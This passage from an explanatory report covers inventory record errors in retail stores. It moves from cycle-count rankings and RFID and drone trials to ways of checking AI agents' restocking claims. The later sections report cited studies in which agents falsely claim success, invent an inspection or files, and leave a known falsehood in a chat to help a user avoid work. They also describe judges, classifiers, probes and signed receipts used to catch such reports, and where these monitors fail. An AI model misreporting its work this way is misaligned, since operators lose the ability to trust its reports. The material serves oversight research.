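| Most units sold since the last count | 8.7% | Far fewer than the two rules below |
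| Lowest recorded stock | Less than random | 42.2% |
| Bayesian record | About the same as most units sold | 38.7% |
| Random selection | 4% | 4% |

An unknown stockout is a product that has run out although its record shows some in stock. To find these, the researchers used the Bayesian record to rank products by how likely they were to have run out, with the most likely first. When looking for wrong records, they instead ranked the products with the most uncertain stock first.

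About 155 of the 500 product records were wrong, so checking 4% of them, or 20 records, could have found at most 13% of the errors. Choosing the 20 by sales would have found 8.7%, or about 13 wrong records, compared with six if they were chosen at random.

Unknown stockouts are rarer and easier to predict. If 1% of products have one, a store with 500 products has five. Counting the 20 products with the lowest recorded stock would find about two of them, while counting 20 random products would usually find none.

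The rules do well at different goals because the two kinds of error arise differently. Employees and customers have more chances to cause an error with products that sell a lot. But these products also tend to have more stock, so a small error seldom means the shelf is empty. If a record shows only two units and is too high by two, the shelf is empty.

A store that wants to find both kinds of error can split its list between two rankings. Lists that combined the sales rule with the lowest-stock rule did better on both goals than lists that combined the two Bayesian rankings. The Bayesian record is more flexible because a store can rank products by whatever it cares about, such as the expected size of an overstatement, but it requires estimates of demand and unrecorded losses for every product. A simple rule only requires sorting by one column.

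Counting the products that had gone longest without a count was not among the best methods for finding errors overall or unknown stockouts, but it did better at finding records that were too low. Many stores do something similar when they count every product in a category equally often.

Every method did worse on slow-selling products. The best methods found over 60% of the errors that a perfect list of the same length would have found among products with above-median turnover, but no more than 40% among the rest. Errors that were large relative to a product's usual stock were even harder to find, and the best method found only 15% of those a perfect list would have.

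DeHoratius and colleagues also estimated that a complete gap scan, which takes about two hours in an average dm store, would have found 2.6% of the wrong records on the day of the test, compared with 3.1% for an equally long Bayesian list and 3.0% for one based on sales.

The researchers estimate that better lists could raise sales at dm's German stores by up to €29 million a year. The estimate ignores customers who buy a substitute when a product is missing, so the gain may be smaller. The test covered only one retailer at one time. It measured how many errors a single round of counts would find, not whether records would stay more accurate over the years.

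**These rankings could miss a false restock.** After the agent records 50 packs that never came, the battery record shows 60, so batteries move down a list that starts with the lowest recorded stock. Once the shelf is empty, they also stop moving up the list based on sales. The Bayesian version tested at dm assumes the delivery was real. Two other rules in the test were based on unusually long gaps between sales and would move batteries up the list. They found far fewer unknown stockouts than the best methods at dm, possibly because dm's daily lists already covered products that had stopped selling. They might find more in a store without such lists.

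### Checks triggered by missing sales

The simplest way to use a gap in sales is to send someone to check the shelf after a set number of days without a sale. Chen (2021), in *Fixing Phantom Stockouts*, proved that this kind of rule is optimal under a simple model of unrecorded losses. DeHoratius and colleagues describe the model as one in which a product's whole stock can vanish unnoticed in any period. A restock that was recorded but never happened has a similar effect once the old stock has sold. Chen's simulations suggest that the rule also works well for other patterns of loss.

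Oliva and colleagues used such a trigger in the field experiment that sent outside auditors to stores. The experiment covered four products in 60 stores for 12 weeks, according to DeHoratius and colleagues. Because it covered so few products, the program's low cost may not apply to slow sellers.

Chuang (2017), in *Fixing shelf out-of-stock with signals in point-of-sale data*, includes the cost of a check in the rule. The store estimates the profit it has probably lost so far, which is the product of three numbers:

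expected loss = normal profit per day × chance that the shelf is empty × days it has probably been empty

It sends someone to check as soon as this loss reaches the cost of checking. The past loss is only a guide, since a check can prevent only future losses.

The earlier example illustrates the rule, although Chuang's full model also allows for a shelf that empties partway through the gap. Suppose a check costs as much as the store earns from selling two units. For the product that sells two a day, the expected loss after one day without sales is 0.28 × 2 × 1, or the profit on about 0.6 units. After two days it is 0.74 × 2 × 2, or the profit on about 3 units, so the store should check then. For the product that sells 0.1 a day, the expected loss doesn't reach the profit on two units until day 34.

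The rule has to allow for employees who refill shelves without telling anyone. If a worker might already have fixed the problem, a long gap in sales is more likely to be due to chance, and the probability of an empty shelf may never approach 100%. Chuang found that stores that ignore such fixes send people to check too early and waste their time.

In simulations with settings drawn from a large retailer, adding these checks to a regular shelf count significantly lowered costs for products with higher demand. The simulations measured gaps in hours rather than days. The supermarket chain Albert Heijn has used hourly sales data in this way, according to a study that Chuang cites.

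A gap in sales suggests that goods are missing from the shelf, but the total in the record may still be right because the goods may be in the backroom. In that case, an employee only has to bring them out.

### Comparing many stores at once

A product's past sales may be a poor guide to how much it should be selling now, for example after a price change. Farias, Li and Peng (2024), in *Fixing Inventory Inaccuracies at Scale*, therefore compare sales across stores and products. Suppose one store usually sells twice as much of everything as another. If the smaller store sells 10 packs of batteries in a week, the larger one should sell about 20. If the larger store sells only 3, its shelf may have been empty for much of the week.

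The method puts the sales figures in a matrix with a row for each store and a column for each product. It assumes that the matrix of expected sales has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns, such as store size and product popularity, explain most of the normal differences. It first estimates these patterns from all the figures, then estimates how common unusually low sales are and how far they fall below normal. From this, it calculates the probability that each figure is abnormal and flags as many as it can without exceeding a chosen rate of false alarms.

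An earlier version of the work, Farias, Li and Peng's *Near-Optimal Entrywise Anomaly Detection for Low-Rank Matrices with Sub-Exponential Noise* (2020), includes a test on weekly sales of 290 products in 2,481 stores. Nobody had counted the shelves, so the researchers treated the real sales as normal, added random variation and lowered some figures to create abnormal ones. They then measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen abnormal figure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

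| Method | Abnormal figure ranked higher |
|---|---:|
| An established method for finding anomalies in a matrix | 56.6% |
| Farias and colleagues' method | 67.2% |
| An ideal method that knows the normal sales rates | 73.3% |

Even the ideal method made many mistakes, because the average sales figure was only 2.64 units and low sales often occur by chance. The researchers left tests on real anomalies to future work, so these results don't show how many wrong records the method would find in practice. Its main advantage may be scale, since the researchers expect it to process a matrix of 70,000 by 10,000 entries, with 10 million filled in, within minutes.

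Agents could cause errors that this comparison misses. If the same model runs every store and misreads one supplier's confirmations, that supplier's products could run out everywhere in the same week. The software might then classify the drop in sales as lower demand. A chain could guard against this by also comparing sales with those from earlier weeks or from stores where people still record deliveries.

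### Traces of a real delivery

Sales are only one sign that a delivery took place. The supplier normally sends an invoice, and a worker may scan the boxes at the loading dock. If an agent records a delivery but these traces are missing, that is evidence against the record. The strength of this evidence depends on how often real deliveries leave such traces and how often the traces appear without a delivery.

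Suppose an agent records that a supplier delivered 20 light bulbs to a store that had none left. The store sells one bulb every two days on average. Assume that 1% of the agent's delivery claims are false, as in the earlier estimate for an agent whose restocks fail 2% of the time. A week later, the store has no dock scan, no invoice and no bulb sales. The percentages for the scan and invoice are invented for this example, while those for sales follow from the Poisson distribution.

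| Evidence after a week | How likely if the bulbs came | How likely if they didn't | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet considered | | | 1% |
| No dock scan | 5% | 99% | 17% |
| No invoice either | 10% | 70% | 58% |
| No sales either | 3% | 100% | 98% |

Each row updates the odds that the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is false / chance if it is true)

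The odds that the claim is false start at 1 to 99. A missing scan is about 20 times as likely if the bulbs never came, which changes the odds to about 1 to 5, or a 17% chance. The missing invoice is weaker evidence because real invoices can be late. Some suppliers also bill for goods that never arrive, so an invoice doesn't prove delivery. With these numbers, finding only an invoice would lower the chance of a false claim from 1% to about 0.3%, while finding a scan would lower it to about 0.01%.

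Using the scan alone to choose which deliveries to check could save the store a lot of work. Among 1,000 delivery claims, 10 would be false, and almost all of those would lack a scan. About 50 of the 990 true claims would also lack one. By checking these 60 or so deliveries, the store would find nearly every false claim without inspecting the other 940. In most of these checks, the store would find that the goods had arrived, so it should look at the shelf before correcting a record that lacks a scan.

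A store could estimate the percentages for its own deliveries by counting goods after a random sample of claims and noting which traces exist. Classifiers trained on agents' transcripts could also give each claim its own starting probability.

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the traces go missing independently. If one network failure blocked both the scan and the invoice, the two gaps count as one piece of evidence. The store can look at other deliveries from the same day. If none of them has a scan, a broken scanner is more likely than a day of false claims, unless the same agent recorded them all.

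Traces can also reveal an unrecorded action. In the shampoo example, 50 bottles arrived without an entry, so the record showed 30 when the shelf held 80. If nobody corrects it, the record falls below zero when the store sells the 31st bottle. A negative record must be wrong, and dm's daily counting lists include products that have one. An invoice that matches no recorded delivery could reveal the same error much sooner.

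### Claims that are hard to test

When an action is rare, there are few past examples to show what traces it should leave. A store may have records of thousands of battery deliveries but only one or two safety inspections. One vending machine agent invented an inspection. The lack of an inspector's invoice would have been weak evidence of this unless the operator knew that real inspections produced one. New products present a similar problem because nobody knows how fast they should sell. A week without sales may mean that the shelf is empty or that customers don't want the product.

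Some traces appear too slowly to prevent much damage. If the store had 10 light bulbs on the shelf before the false delivery and sold one every two days, its sales would look the same for about 20 days whether or not the other 20 bulbs had come. It would then take almost two more weeks to miss six expected sales. The dock scan is useful because it should appear on the day of the delivery, however slowly the product sells.

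Updating a forecast can also weaken the evidence that a shelf is empty. Suppose software expects two sales a day, but lowers its forecast to 0.1 after a week with none. Each further day without sales then looks normal and adds almost nothing to the probability that the shelf is empty. The store can avoid this by using a forecast from before sales stopped.

Traces that the agent writes, such as goods receipts, are not evidence that a delivery came if the agent would write them either way. The same applies to a dock scan if the agent can enter one without anyone handling a box.

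An agent can also change what an outside trace means without faking it. If it takes the light bulbs off sale or raises their price sharply, the lack of sales has another explanation. A store that uses sales as evidence therefore needs to know about such changes, ideally from the checkout system rather than the agent's report.

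## Sensors and photographs as evidence of physical events

Sensors can provide evidence of a delivery without relying on an agent's entries. But each kind of sensor measures something narrower than whether 50 packs of batteries are on the shelf, so a person or program has to infer the rest.

### What each sensor measures

A barcode scan shows that a label was in front of a scanner. An ordinary retail barcode identifies the product, not the individual pack, so the data look the same whether a worker scans five packs once each or one pack five times.

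A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a chip with a small antenna. The usual kind has no battery, so it draws power from the radio waves of a nearby reader and sends back a number. Hardgrave, Aloysius and colleagues note in *Does RFID Improve Inventory Accuracy?* (2008) that a reader can identify hundreds of tags per second without a clear view of them. If every tag has its own number, software can discard repeated readings of the same tag. A reading shows that a tag was near the reader, but not that it was still attached to the product.

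Cameras fixed above a shelf or mounted on a robot in the aisles capture the front of the shelf. They can show that a shelf is empty, but if the front row is full, someone has to guess how many packs are behind it. Warehouse drones photograph pallets and read their labels, but the photographs and labels don't show whether a pallet still holds all its boxes. A scale under a shelf measures total weight. If a pack of batteries weighs 100 grams, a reading of 6 kg suggests 60 packs, but six one-kilogram bags of sugar would weigh the same.

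### Events and the present state

Some sensors register events, such as a box passing through a door, while others register the present state, such as what is on a shelf now. RFID can do either, depending on whether the reader is fixed to a doorway or a worker carries it along the shelves.

Hardgrave and colleagues describe the trail of one tagged box in August 2007. It left a distribution center at 8:23 a.m. and reached a store at 8:31 p.m. Two days later, at 3:01 p.m., it passed the door between the backroom and the sales floor. It passed the door again at 3:47 and reached the box crusher at 3:49. A worker probably took the box to the sales floor, filled the shelf and threw the empty box away. But no reader registered the goods going onto the shelf, and the trail would look the same if the worker had put them in the wrong aisle.

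The direction of travel is also an inference. If the reader had missed the box at 3:01, the 3:47 reading would have looked like a full box going out to the sales floor, and only the crusher reading two minutes later would have suggested otherwise.

When a sensor misses an event, the error stays in the record. Suppose a store receives one box of 24 packs a week and updates its record from a door reader that misses 2% of boxes. Over a year, the reader has a 65% chance of missing at least one box. Each missed box leaves the record 24 packs too low, and later deliveries don't correct it.

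Now suppose that a worker instead checks the shelf every week with a handheld reader that misses 2% of tags, and that software replaces the record with the result. With 60 packs on the shelf, the reader misses about one. The next check starts from nothing, so the error is no larger after a year than after a week. In short:

error with an event sensor = all packs missed since the last count

error with a state sensor = packs missed in the latest reading

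A state sensor can't show how the stock reached its current level. If the handheld reader finds 10 packs where the record shows 60, the other 50 may have been stolen or may never have arrived. A working door reader that registered no delivery would suggest that the recorded restock never happened, so the two kinds of sensor are more useful together. A state sensor also has to take readings often, like the daily ones in Kang and Gershwin's simulation.

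### Trials with tags on boxes

The first trial by Hardgrave and colleagues covered about 300 air fresheners at Wal-Mart in 2007. A contractor counted them every day for 23 weeks in eight stores that used tags and eight similar stores that did not. The suppliers tagged boxes, not single items, so the readers worked as event sensors.

After 10 weeks, the first eight stores began to correct their records automatically. For example, if a record showed no stock, but a reader had registered a box of 12 arriving and no reader had registered it leaving the backroom, the record had to be too low. The system corrected only records that were too low, so it would not have lowered the battery record after a false restock.

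The share of products with records more than two units too low fell by 13 percentage points relative to the control stores. Employees made 2.0 corrections of such records per store per week, down from 3.4, while the system made 5.6. Wal-Mart kept the underlying accuracy confidential, so the 13 points could be most of the errors or a small part of them.

*RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (Hardgrave, Aloysius and Goyal, 2010), a working paper published in a journal in 2013, appears to analyze the same trial, so the two results should count as one piece of evidence. The product category, trial length, number of stores with automatic corrections and 41% drop in manual corrections all match. However, this paper describes five control stores, all with readers installed, whereas the earlier one describes eight with none.

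In the later analysis, the average error of the corrected records fell by 26% at the time of the correction, from 7.1 to 5.3 units. Most of the error may have remained because the system often raised a record only to the minimum the readings proved. For example, if a store had an unopened box of 24 units in the backroom and 10 more units on the shelf, the system would raise the record to 24, which is still 10 too low.

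The same paper reports a larger trial with 62 stores, half of which used automatic corrections. A contractor counted 1,268 products in five categories shortly before the system started and again about seven weeks after. This time the researchers measured errors in both directions.

| Category | Change in average error, control stores | Change in average error, stores using tags | Reported improvement |
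|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baby formula | +0.9 units | −2.0 units | 82% |
| Floor care | −0.2 units | −0.9 units | 45% |
| Air fresheners | −1.1 units | −2.7 units | 30% |
| Quick cleaners | +1.7 units | +1.3 units | 17% |
| Furniture | −0.1 units | +0.2 units | Not significant |

Hardgrave and colleagues conclude that tags help most with products that sell quickly and stand close together on the shelf, which are also the products whose records tend to go wrong. For quick cleaners, though, errors grew in stores with and without tags, and only a little less in those with tags.

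The result for baby formula is hard to explain. Retailers told the researchers that it is often stolen, and a tag on a box cannot detect the theft of a single can. Automatic corrections may have prevented some mistaken manual corrections, which store managers considered an important source of error. The researchers suggest this to explain why errors kept falling in the first trial, but they had no firm evidence for it.

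Employees could in theory collect the same information by scanning a barcode on every box at every door. Hardgrave and colleagues think the labor would cost too much and that employees are unlikely to scan every box.

### Tags on every item

RFID tags on individual items let a store measure its current stock directly. In *Item-Level RFID for Apparel*, Hardgrave, Miles and Mitchell (2009) studied about 10,000 pairs of jeans in two Bloomingdale's stores, one of which used tags. Workers counted the jeans two or three times a week for 13 weeks, but the stores did not correct their records. The share of exactly correct records therefore kept falling, by 3 percentage points in the store with tags and 4 in the other.

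The researchers then used the tag counts to correct a copy of the first store's records, and the share that were exactly correct rose by 27 percentage points. They may also have used the tag counts as the true stock when they measured this accuracy. If so, the result shows how much frequent corrections could help when tag counts are accurate, but not whether the counts are accurate.

Bertolini, Bottani and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of RFID technologies on inventory accuracy in the apparel retailing*, tested the accuracy of RFID stock counts. They tagged every item in an Italian fashion store and had an employee count the stock by hand as a benchmark. In two rounds of tests, with about 9,700 items each, the combined RFID counts found 99.5% and 99.3% of the items.

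Barcode counts found 100.5% and 100.3%, or slightly more items than the store had, probably because workers scanned some labels twice. The barcode count in the first round also took more than 100 hours, while the tag counts took a few hours at most. The second round shows how much depends on the care that workers take:

| Time spent on tag counts | Share of items found |
|---|---:|
| 26 minutes | 77% |
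| 41 minutes | 94% |
| 79 minutes, one careful count of each area | 97% |
| 154 minutes, two careful counts of each area | 98% |

In careful counts, the workers moved clothes to expose hidden tags. If software had replaced the store's records with the result of the 26-minute count, about 2,200 items still in the store would have disappeared from the records, and the store might have reordered many of them.

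The last two rows also show that a new reading can correct only some of the errors in an old one. One careful count missed 2.9% of the items. If a second count had missed 2.9% at random, both would have missed only about 0.1%. Both missed 1.7%, so the two counts must have missed many of the same items. A tag that doesn't respond because of its position will probably not respond in a later count either, unless someone moves it.

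*The effectiveness of RFID in backroom and sales floor inventory management* (Goyal, Hardgrave and colleagues, 2016) reports three field experiments with item tags at two large retailers. Record errors and stockouts fell considerably overall, and fell more for products kept mainly on the sales floor. Record errors did not fall significantly for products kept mainly in the backroom. Rekik and colleagues put the reduction in record error at up to 80%. They list only two stores for each of two experiments, so an unrelated change in one store could have affected the result.

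RetailWire's *Is RFID reinventing retail selling floors* quotes the head of a retailer that updates its store records weekly using RFID tags in products from Nike, Adidas and other brands. He said accuracy improved by 20% in 70 stores, but this is the company's own figure, and he did not say how it measured accuracy.

### Drones in warehouses

Drones make it practical to check a warehouse far more often. Corvus Robotics, which sells drones, reports in *How LAPP Rebuilt Its Inventory Process with Autonomous Drones* that a warehouse in Indiana switched from counting the whole building by hand twice a year to flying Corvus drones every night. If an error arises at a random time, the switch cuts the average wait until the next check from three months to about half a day. The shorter wait applies only to errors the drones can detect.

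Accuracy figures for drones also come mostly from the companies involved. Automated Warehouse's *NFI Industries' inventory drone deployment takes flight with Gather AI* describes a 2023 trial in one aisle. NFI, the warehouse operator, reported 99.98% accuracy in reading pallet labels during the second month. Including setup time, the drones worked five times faster than employees with scanners. Electronics360's *Warehouse drone achieves 99.9% inventory accuracy* (2025) reports a similar figure for a Corvus system at another operator.

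NFI's figure describes labels, so it doesn't show how often a pallet's contents matched the record. Gather AI, which supplied the drones, says its software can also detect empty locations and estimate the number of boxes from the photographs. Detecting an empty location would reveal that an agent had falsely recorded a pallet as stored there. Detecting a half-full pallet recorded as full depends on the box estimates, and the article doesn't give their accuracy.

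Drones also don't reach every location. *AI-powered warehouses*, a study by Kook and Ruiz Mugica sponsored by the drone maker Verity, puts drone coverage at 64% in one US warehouse, with a target of 90%. Even a drone that reads labels accurately can't find false records in areas it doesn't scan.

*Fast Autonomous Flight in Warehouses for Inventory Applications* (2018) tested a drone that searched a small area of a warehouse for 13 printed markers. The drone found 11 and reported none that weren't there. A shadow partly covered one of the two it missed, and air from the drone's rotors flipped the other, which was loosely attached. Poor light also limited the drone's speed, because the cameras needed longer exposures, which blurred the images.

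### Missing goods and missing readings

A sensor can miss goods that are present or register goods that are absent. The first error makes the recorded stock too low. The second is more dangerous when an agent has recorded a restock that didn't happen, because it seems to confirm the agent's claim.

Unread tags are a failure of the first kind. ITAB's *The Role of RFID in Generating Inventory Accuracy* notes that tags work poorly on products made mostly of metal or containing thick liquids, and that tagging cheap, fast-selling goods may not be worth the cost. Batteries are largely metal, so a shelf scale might work better for them. Cameras also miss items when a shopper or a stack of boxes blocks the view.

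*An Analysis of Imperfect RFID Visibility in a Multi echelon Supply Chain* (2016) simulates stores and warehouses that base all their ordering decisions on RFID tag readings. The tags were potentially valuable even though the readers missed some of them. But the simulation also showed unexpected effects on record error, so a store that adopts such a system should keep checking its records by hand.

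The second kind of failure often begins when a tag or label is separated from the goods. A door reader detects the tag on a box returning from the sales floor in the same way whether the box is empty or half full. At Bloomingdale's, employees removed the tags at the checkout and threw them away. A tag left in a drawer near the shelves could have made a sold pair of jeans appear to be still in stock.

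Location data can also be wrong. If a handheld reader picks up tags through a backroom wall, software may record those goods as being on the sales floor. The difference matters to customers. RFID Journal's *Platt Retail Institute Finds RFID-Based Inventory Accuracy, Sales and Satisfaction Gains* reports that before Macy's introduced tags, 5.5% of the goods that should have been on the sales floor were not there.

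People can also scan without moving anything. Suppose the worker the agent booked to bring 50 packs of batteries scans the shelf label 50 times and goes home. The log then shows 50 scans at the right place. If the scans took only 30 seconds, someone might notice that this left no time to unpack a box, but slower scans would look normal. In both cases, a scale under the shelf would show no change in weight.

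### Fabricated photographs

Delivery companies often ask for a photograph as proof that a driver left the goods. In a case reported in January 2026, a driver for the delivery service DoorDash accepted an order in Austin, Texas, and immediately marked it as delivered. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) reports that the driver never brought the food and instead submitted an AI-generated image of it at the front door of the customer, Byrne Hobart. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded Hobart.

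The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* notes that the fake image roughly matched the leaded glass, tiled porch and doormat of the real door. A familiar background is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is new or real. Flat lighting, squared-off composition and an airbrushed look showed that the image was fake. A company can't count on such flaws, because a better image generator may not produce them.

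The timing was a better clue. Nobody can collect and deliver a meal in the moment after accepting the order, and software could have flagged the timing without examining the image.

Hobart could see his own doorstep for himself, but he conceded that his story would also be "pretty easy" to fake. ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026) reports that his story gained support when someone else in Austin described the same experience with a driver of the same name. A customer who wants a free meal could invent a missing delivery, so the company can't rely on a complaint alone.

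A store that relies on photographs of restocked shelves faces the same problem. A worker could send a fabricated picture, and an honest agent would then record a false restock. An agent with access to an image generator could also fabricate the picture itself. None of the cases described here involves an agent faking a photograph of goods, but the agents that fabricated files they couldn't download did something similar.

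### Making evidence harder to fake

The most direct protection is a sensor whose readings go straight into a log that the agent can read but not change. The agent should also be unable to switch the sensor off, change which shelf it covers or choose which of several photographs to keep. Otherwise it could create a gap in the readings and blame it on a fault. The same restrictions should apply to the worker whose delivery the sensor checks.

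When a person has to take the photograph, a time-stamped challenge makes it harder to reuse an old one. Software outside the agent's control picks a random code and asks the worker to write it on a card, place it beside the batteries and send a picture within two minutes. No earlier photograph can contain the code, but an image generator might add it before the deadline, so the challenge protects better against old pictures than against fabricated ones. It works better if the company's app takes the picture and accepts no uploads, though a worker could still point the phone at a screen. A fixed camera that takes pictures at times the worker can't predict avoids that problem.

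A challenge can also require a physical change that shows up on the scale, which a fabricated image wouldn't affect. The software might tell the worker to lift five packs off the shelf and put them back. It could then check whether the scale registered the right drop in weight when the packs were lifted.

Two sources give more protection when the same mistake or trick can't affect both. Suppose a false restock has a 5% chance of getting past a door reader and a 5% chance of getting past a shelf scale. If the two fail independently, only 0.25% of false restocks get past both. But if the sources are a scan and a photograph by the same worker, someone who fakes one will probably fake the other, and the combined chance may stay close to 5%. The DoorDash case had this weakness because the driver supplied both the completed order and the photograph. The company's record of the driver's phone location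 would have been harder to fake with an image generator.

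## Checking an agent's claims against independent evidence

Evidence about a delivery reveals a false report only if someone compares it with the agent's claim. Looking at the shelf is the most reliable way to check the claim, but it takes a worker or a sensor, so operators often use cheaper checks based on the agent's own account, the transcript of its work, its tool log or a database.

Suppose an agent reports that it has restocked 50 packs of batteries, but the shelf still holds 10. The agent might have made up the confirmation without calling the tool that books a worker. The tool might have returned "success" after only adding the request to a queue that nobody processed. Or the booking might have gone through, but the worker didn't come. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

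| Check | Agent made up the booking | Tool only queued the request | Worker never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent again | Sometimes caught | Missed | Missed |
| Have another model read the transcript | Often caught | Caught only if the response mentions the queue | Missed |
| Match the claim to the tool log | Caught | Missed if the log shows only "success" | Missed |
| Query the booking database | Caught | Caught if the request shows as pending | Missed |
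| Observe the shelf | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Observing the shelf catches every case but doesn't show why the packs are missing, so the weaker checks are still useful for finding the cause.

### Asking the agent again

If a manager asks the agent whether the batteries really arrived, the agent can only reread what it already has unless it gets new evidence. If it mistook a booking confirmation for proof of delivery, it will probably do so again. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) tested this kind of check on 1,800 written scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted false statement. Querying the model twice and comparing the answers caught 38% of invented tool calls.

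An agent may also recognize that its claim is false and leave it uncorrected. *Trilemma* (2026) describes an agent that represented an employee, Alice, in a workplace chat. The agent posted that she had never done a staged software rollout, although she had done two. In its reasoning, it noted that the statement was false and that it could edit the message, but it left the claim in place to help Alice avoid a task. It was candid with Alice, so an agent's answer to a follow-up question may depend on who asks.

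Agents do better when they can test their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, the researchers found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and graded it. They compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check.

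The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs but found only 61.4% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. The agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they found.

The 51.5% figure is so low partly because many of the first solutions were wrong. Correct solutions passed the agents' checks about 90% of the time, and wrong ones passed a little under 39% of the time. If 2% of a restocking agent's success reports were false, a report that passed a check this accurate would still have about a 0.9% chance of being false. But the agents in the study could run programs and inspect files, and an agent that can't see the shelf has nothing comparable to test.

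### Having another model read the transcript

Many operators have a second model, called a judge, read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this on 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program checked whether each run had succeeded by comparing the final state with the one the task required.

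Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's last message, such as "has been processed" or "unable to process". In a human check of 200 runs, 91.5% of the labels matched. Agents reported 45% to 48% of their failures as successes in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in the telecom domain. The rate ranged by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

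If every successful run also ended with a success claim, about 7% of all success claims were false (616 of 8,762).

Advani also analyzed 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, in which older models used simulated apps for shopping, email and payments. The agents wrote either "success" or "fail" to a database at the end of each run, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of these failed runs. The analysis leaves out runs with no status and agent designs that never wrote "fail".

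The study scores judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a judge scores two false reports at 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the false report scores higher in five of the six possible false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

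Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, using five kinds of prompt, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the transcript turn by turn. No judge scored above 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 0.64, when it didn't see the agent's last message. Providing the full task specification, which the agent never had, did not improve on that score.

The judges seem to have failed because they treated confident language as evidence of success, and false success reports contain such language. Whatever the real outcome, three of the judges rated runs that ended with a claim of completion as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer models may do better than these judges, which are no longer current.

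Simple text classifiers did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. They use the frequency of words and two-word phrases and can't follow the conversation. Since the labels came from phrases in the last message, a classifier could have just relearned those phrases. However, when Advani removed the last message from the full conversations, the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924. (Both scores are above 0.83, probably because the same tasks appeared in the training and test data here.)

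Classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.7. With 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the best one improved to 0.83. A store would therefore need labeled examples from its own agent, such as restocking reports that a stock count has confirmed or refuted.

Advani also compares what each method finds when it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier found 72% of false successes, although half of its flags were false alarms, and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the published figures imply that about 7% of runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of its runs. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes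 are, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

The AppWorld results are less informative about judges. The best judge scored only 0.54, while a classifier scored 0.95. But this test compared false success reports with honest reports of failure, so the agent had failed in every run. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" each time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. The classifier's score shows that it can distinguish false success reports from honest reports of failure, but the test didn't measure whether it can distinguish false success reports from true ones.

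### When a second party can see the result

The low rate in the telecom domain suggests that agents make fewer false reports when someone else can see the result. The simulated telecom customer could check the phone and change its settings, whereas only the agent could act on the system in the airline and retail domains. If the agent says that mobile data works again and the customer replies that it doesn't, the agent can correct itself before the conversation ends.

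Advani calls this an observation, not a causal claim. Only one domain had this arrangement, and it produced just 15 false successes. The tasks also differed. Telecom agents fixed devices, while the others changed bookings and issued refunds. An agent may find it easier to recognize that a phone still doesn't work than that it has processed a refund incorrectly. The labeling may also have missed false claims about phones, because several of the phrases used to identify false successes concern refunds, orders and bookings.

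A better test would give agents the same telecom tasks with and without a customer who can see the phone. A similar test for restocking would require a person at the shelf to confirm some randomly chosen deliveries, and would compare how often the agent's reports are false with and without that requirement.

### Detecting false reports from a model's internal states

A transcript contains only what the model wrote and what its tools returned. As the model processes text, each of its layers also produces long lists of numbers, called internal states. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to predict whether an agent would report an uncompleted task as completed. The probe combines the internal states from the first step, the last two or three steps before the report, and the report itself.

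The data came from 3,210 runs by three small open models, and 940 of the runs ended in a false report. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for judges that could read the transcript and the files. These judges probably did better than Advani's because the failed tasks involved problems such as broken tools and missing files, which often leave an obvious error in the transcript.

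Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct agents while they worked. Whenever the estimated risk of a false report exceeded 50%, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence. When Qwen3-8B was instructed not to give up easily, these prompts reduced false reports from 81% of runs to 20%. An instruction to report failures honestly reduced them to 33% without the probe and 10% with it.

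The probe may partly be detecting the kind of task rather than whether the report is false. Its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.05 without the state from the first step, before the agent had tried anything. The researchers took the impossible tasks from an existing test and generated the possible ones separately, so the two sets may differ in ways the probe can detect. However, some of the impossible tasks ended in honest reports, so detecting an impossible task would not be enough to tell which reports were false.

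A store can use this method only if it has access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide. The method also can't detect errors that the agent has no sign of. If the booking tool returns "success" for a queued request, the agent receives the same text as for a real booking, so its internal states will be the same too.

### Matching claims to tool logs

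Basu describes a system in which the software that carries out an agent's tool calls keeps a receipt for each one. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of the request and the response. The software signs it with a key that the model can't access, so the model can't forge one. A program then compares each claim in the agent's report with the receipts.

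In Basu's scenarios, comparing reports with receipts caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, with false alarms on 4% of correct reports. It took about 12 milliseconds per report. Real false reports may be harder to catch, since the ones in this test came from a fixed set of alterations, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". A receipt that the report doesn't mention can also reveal an unrecorded action.

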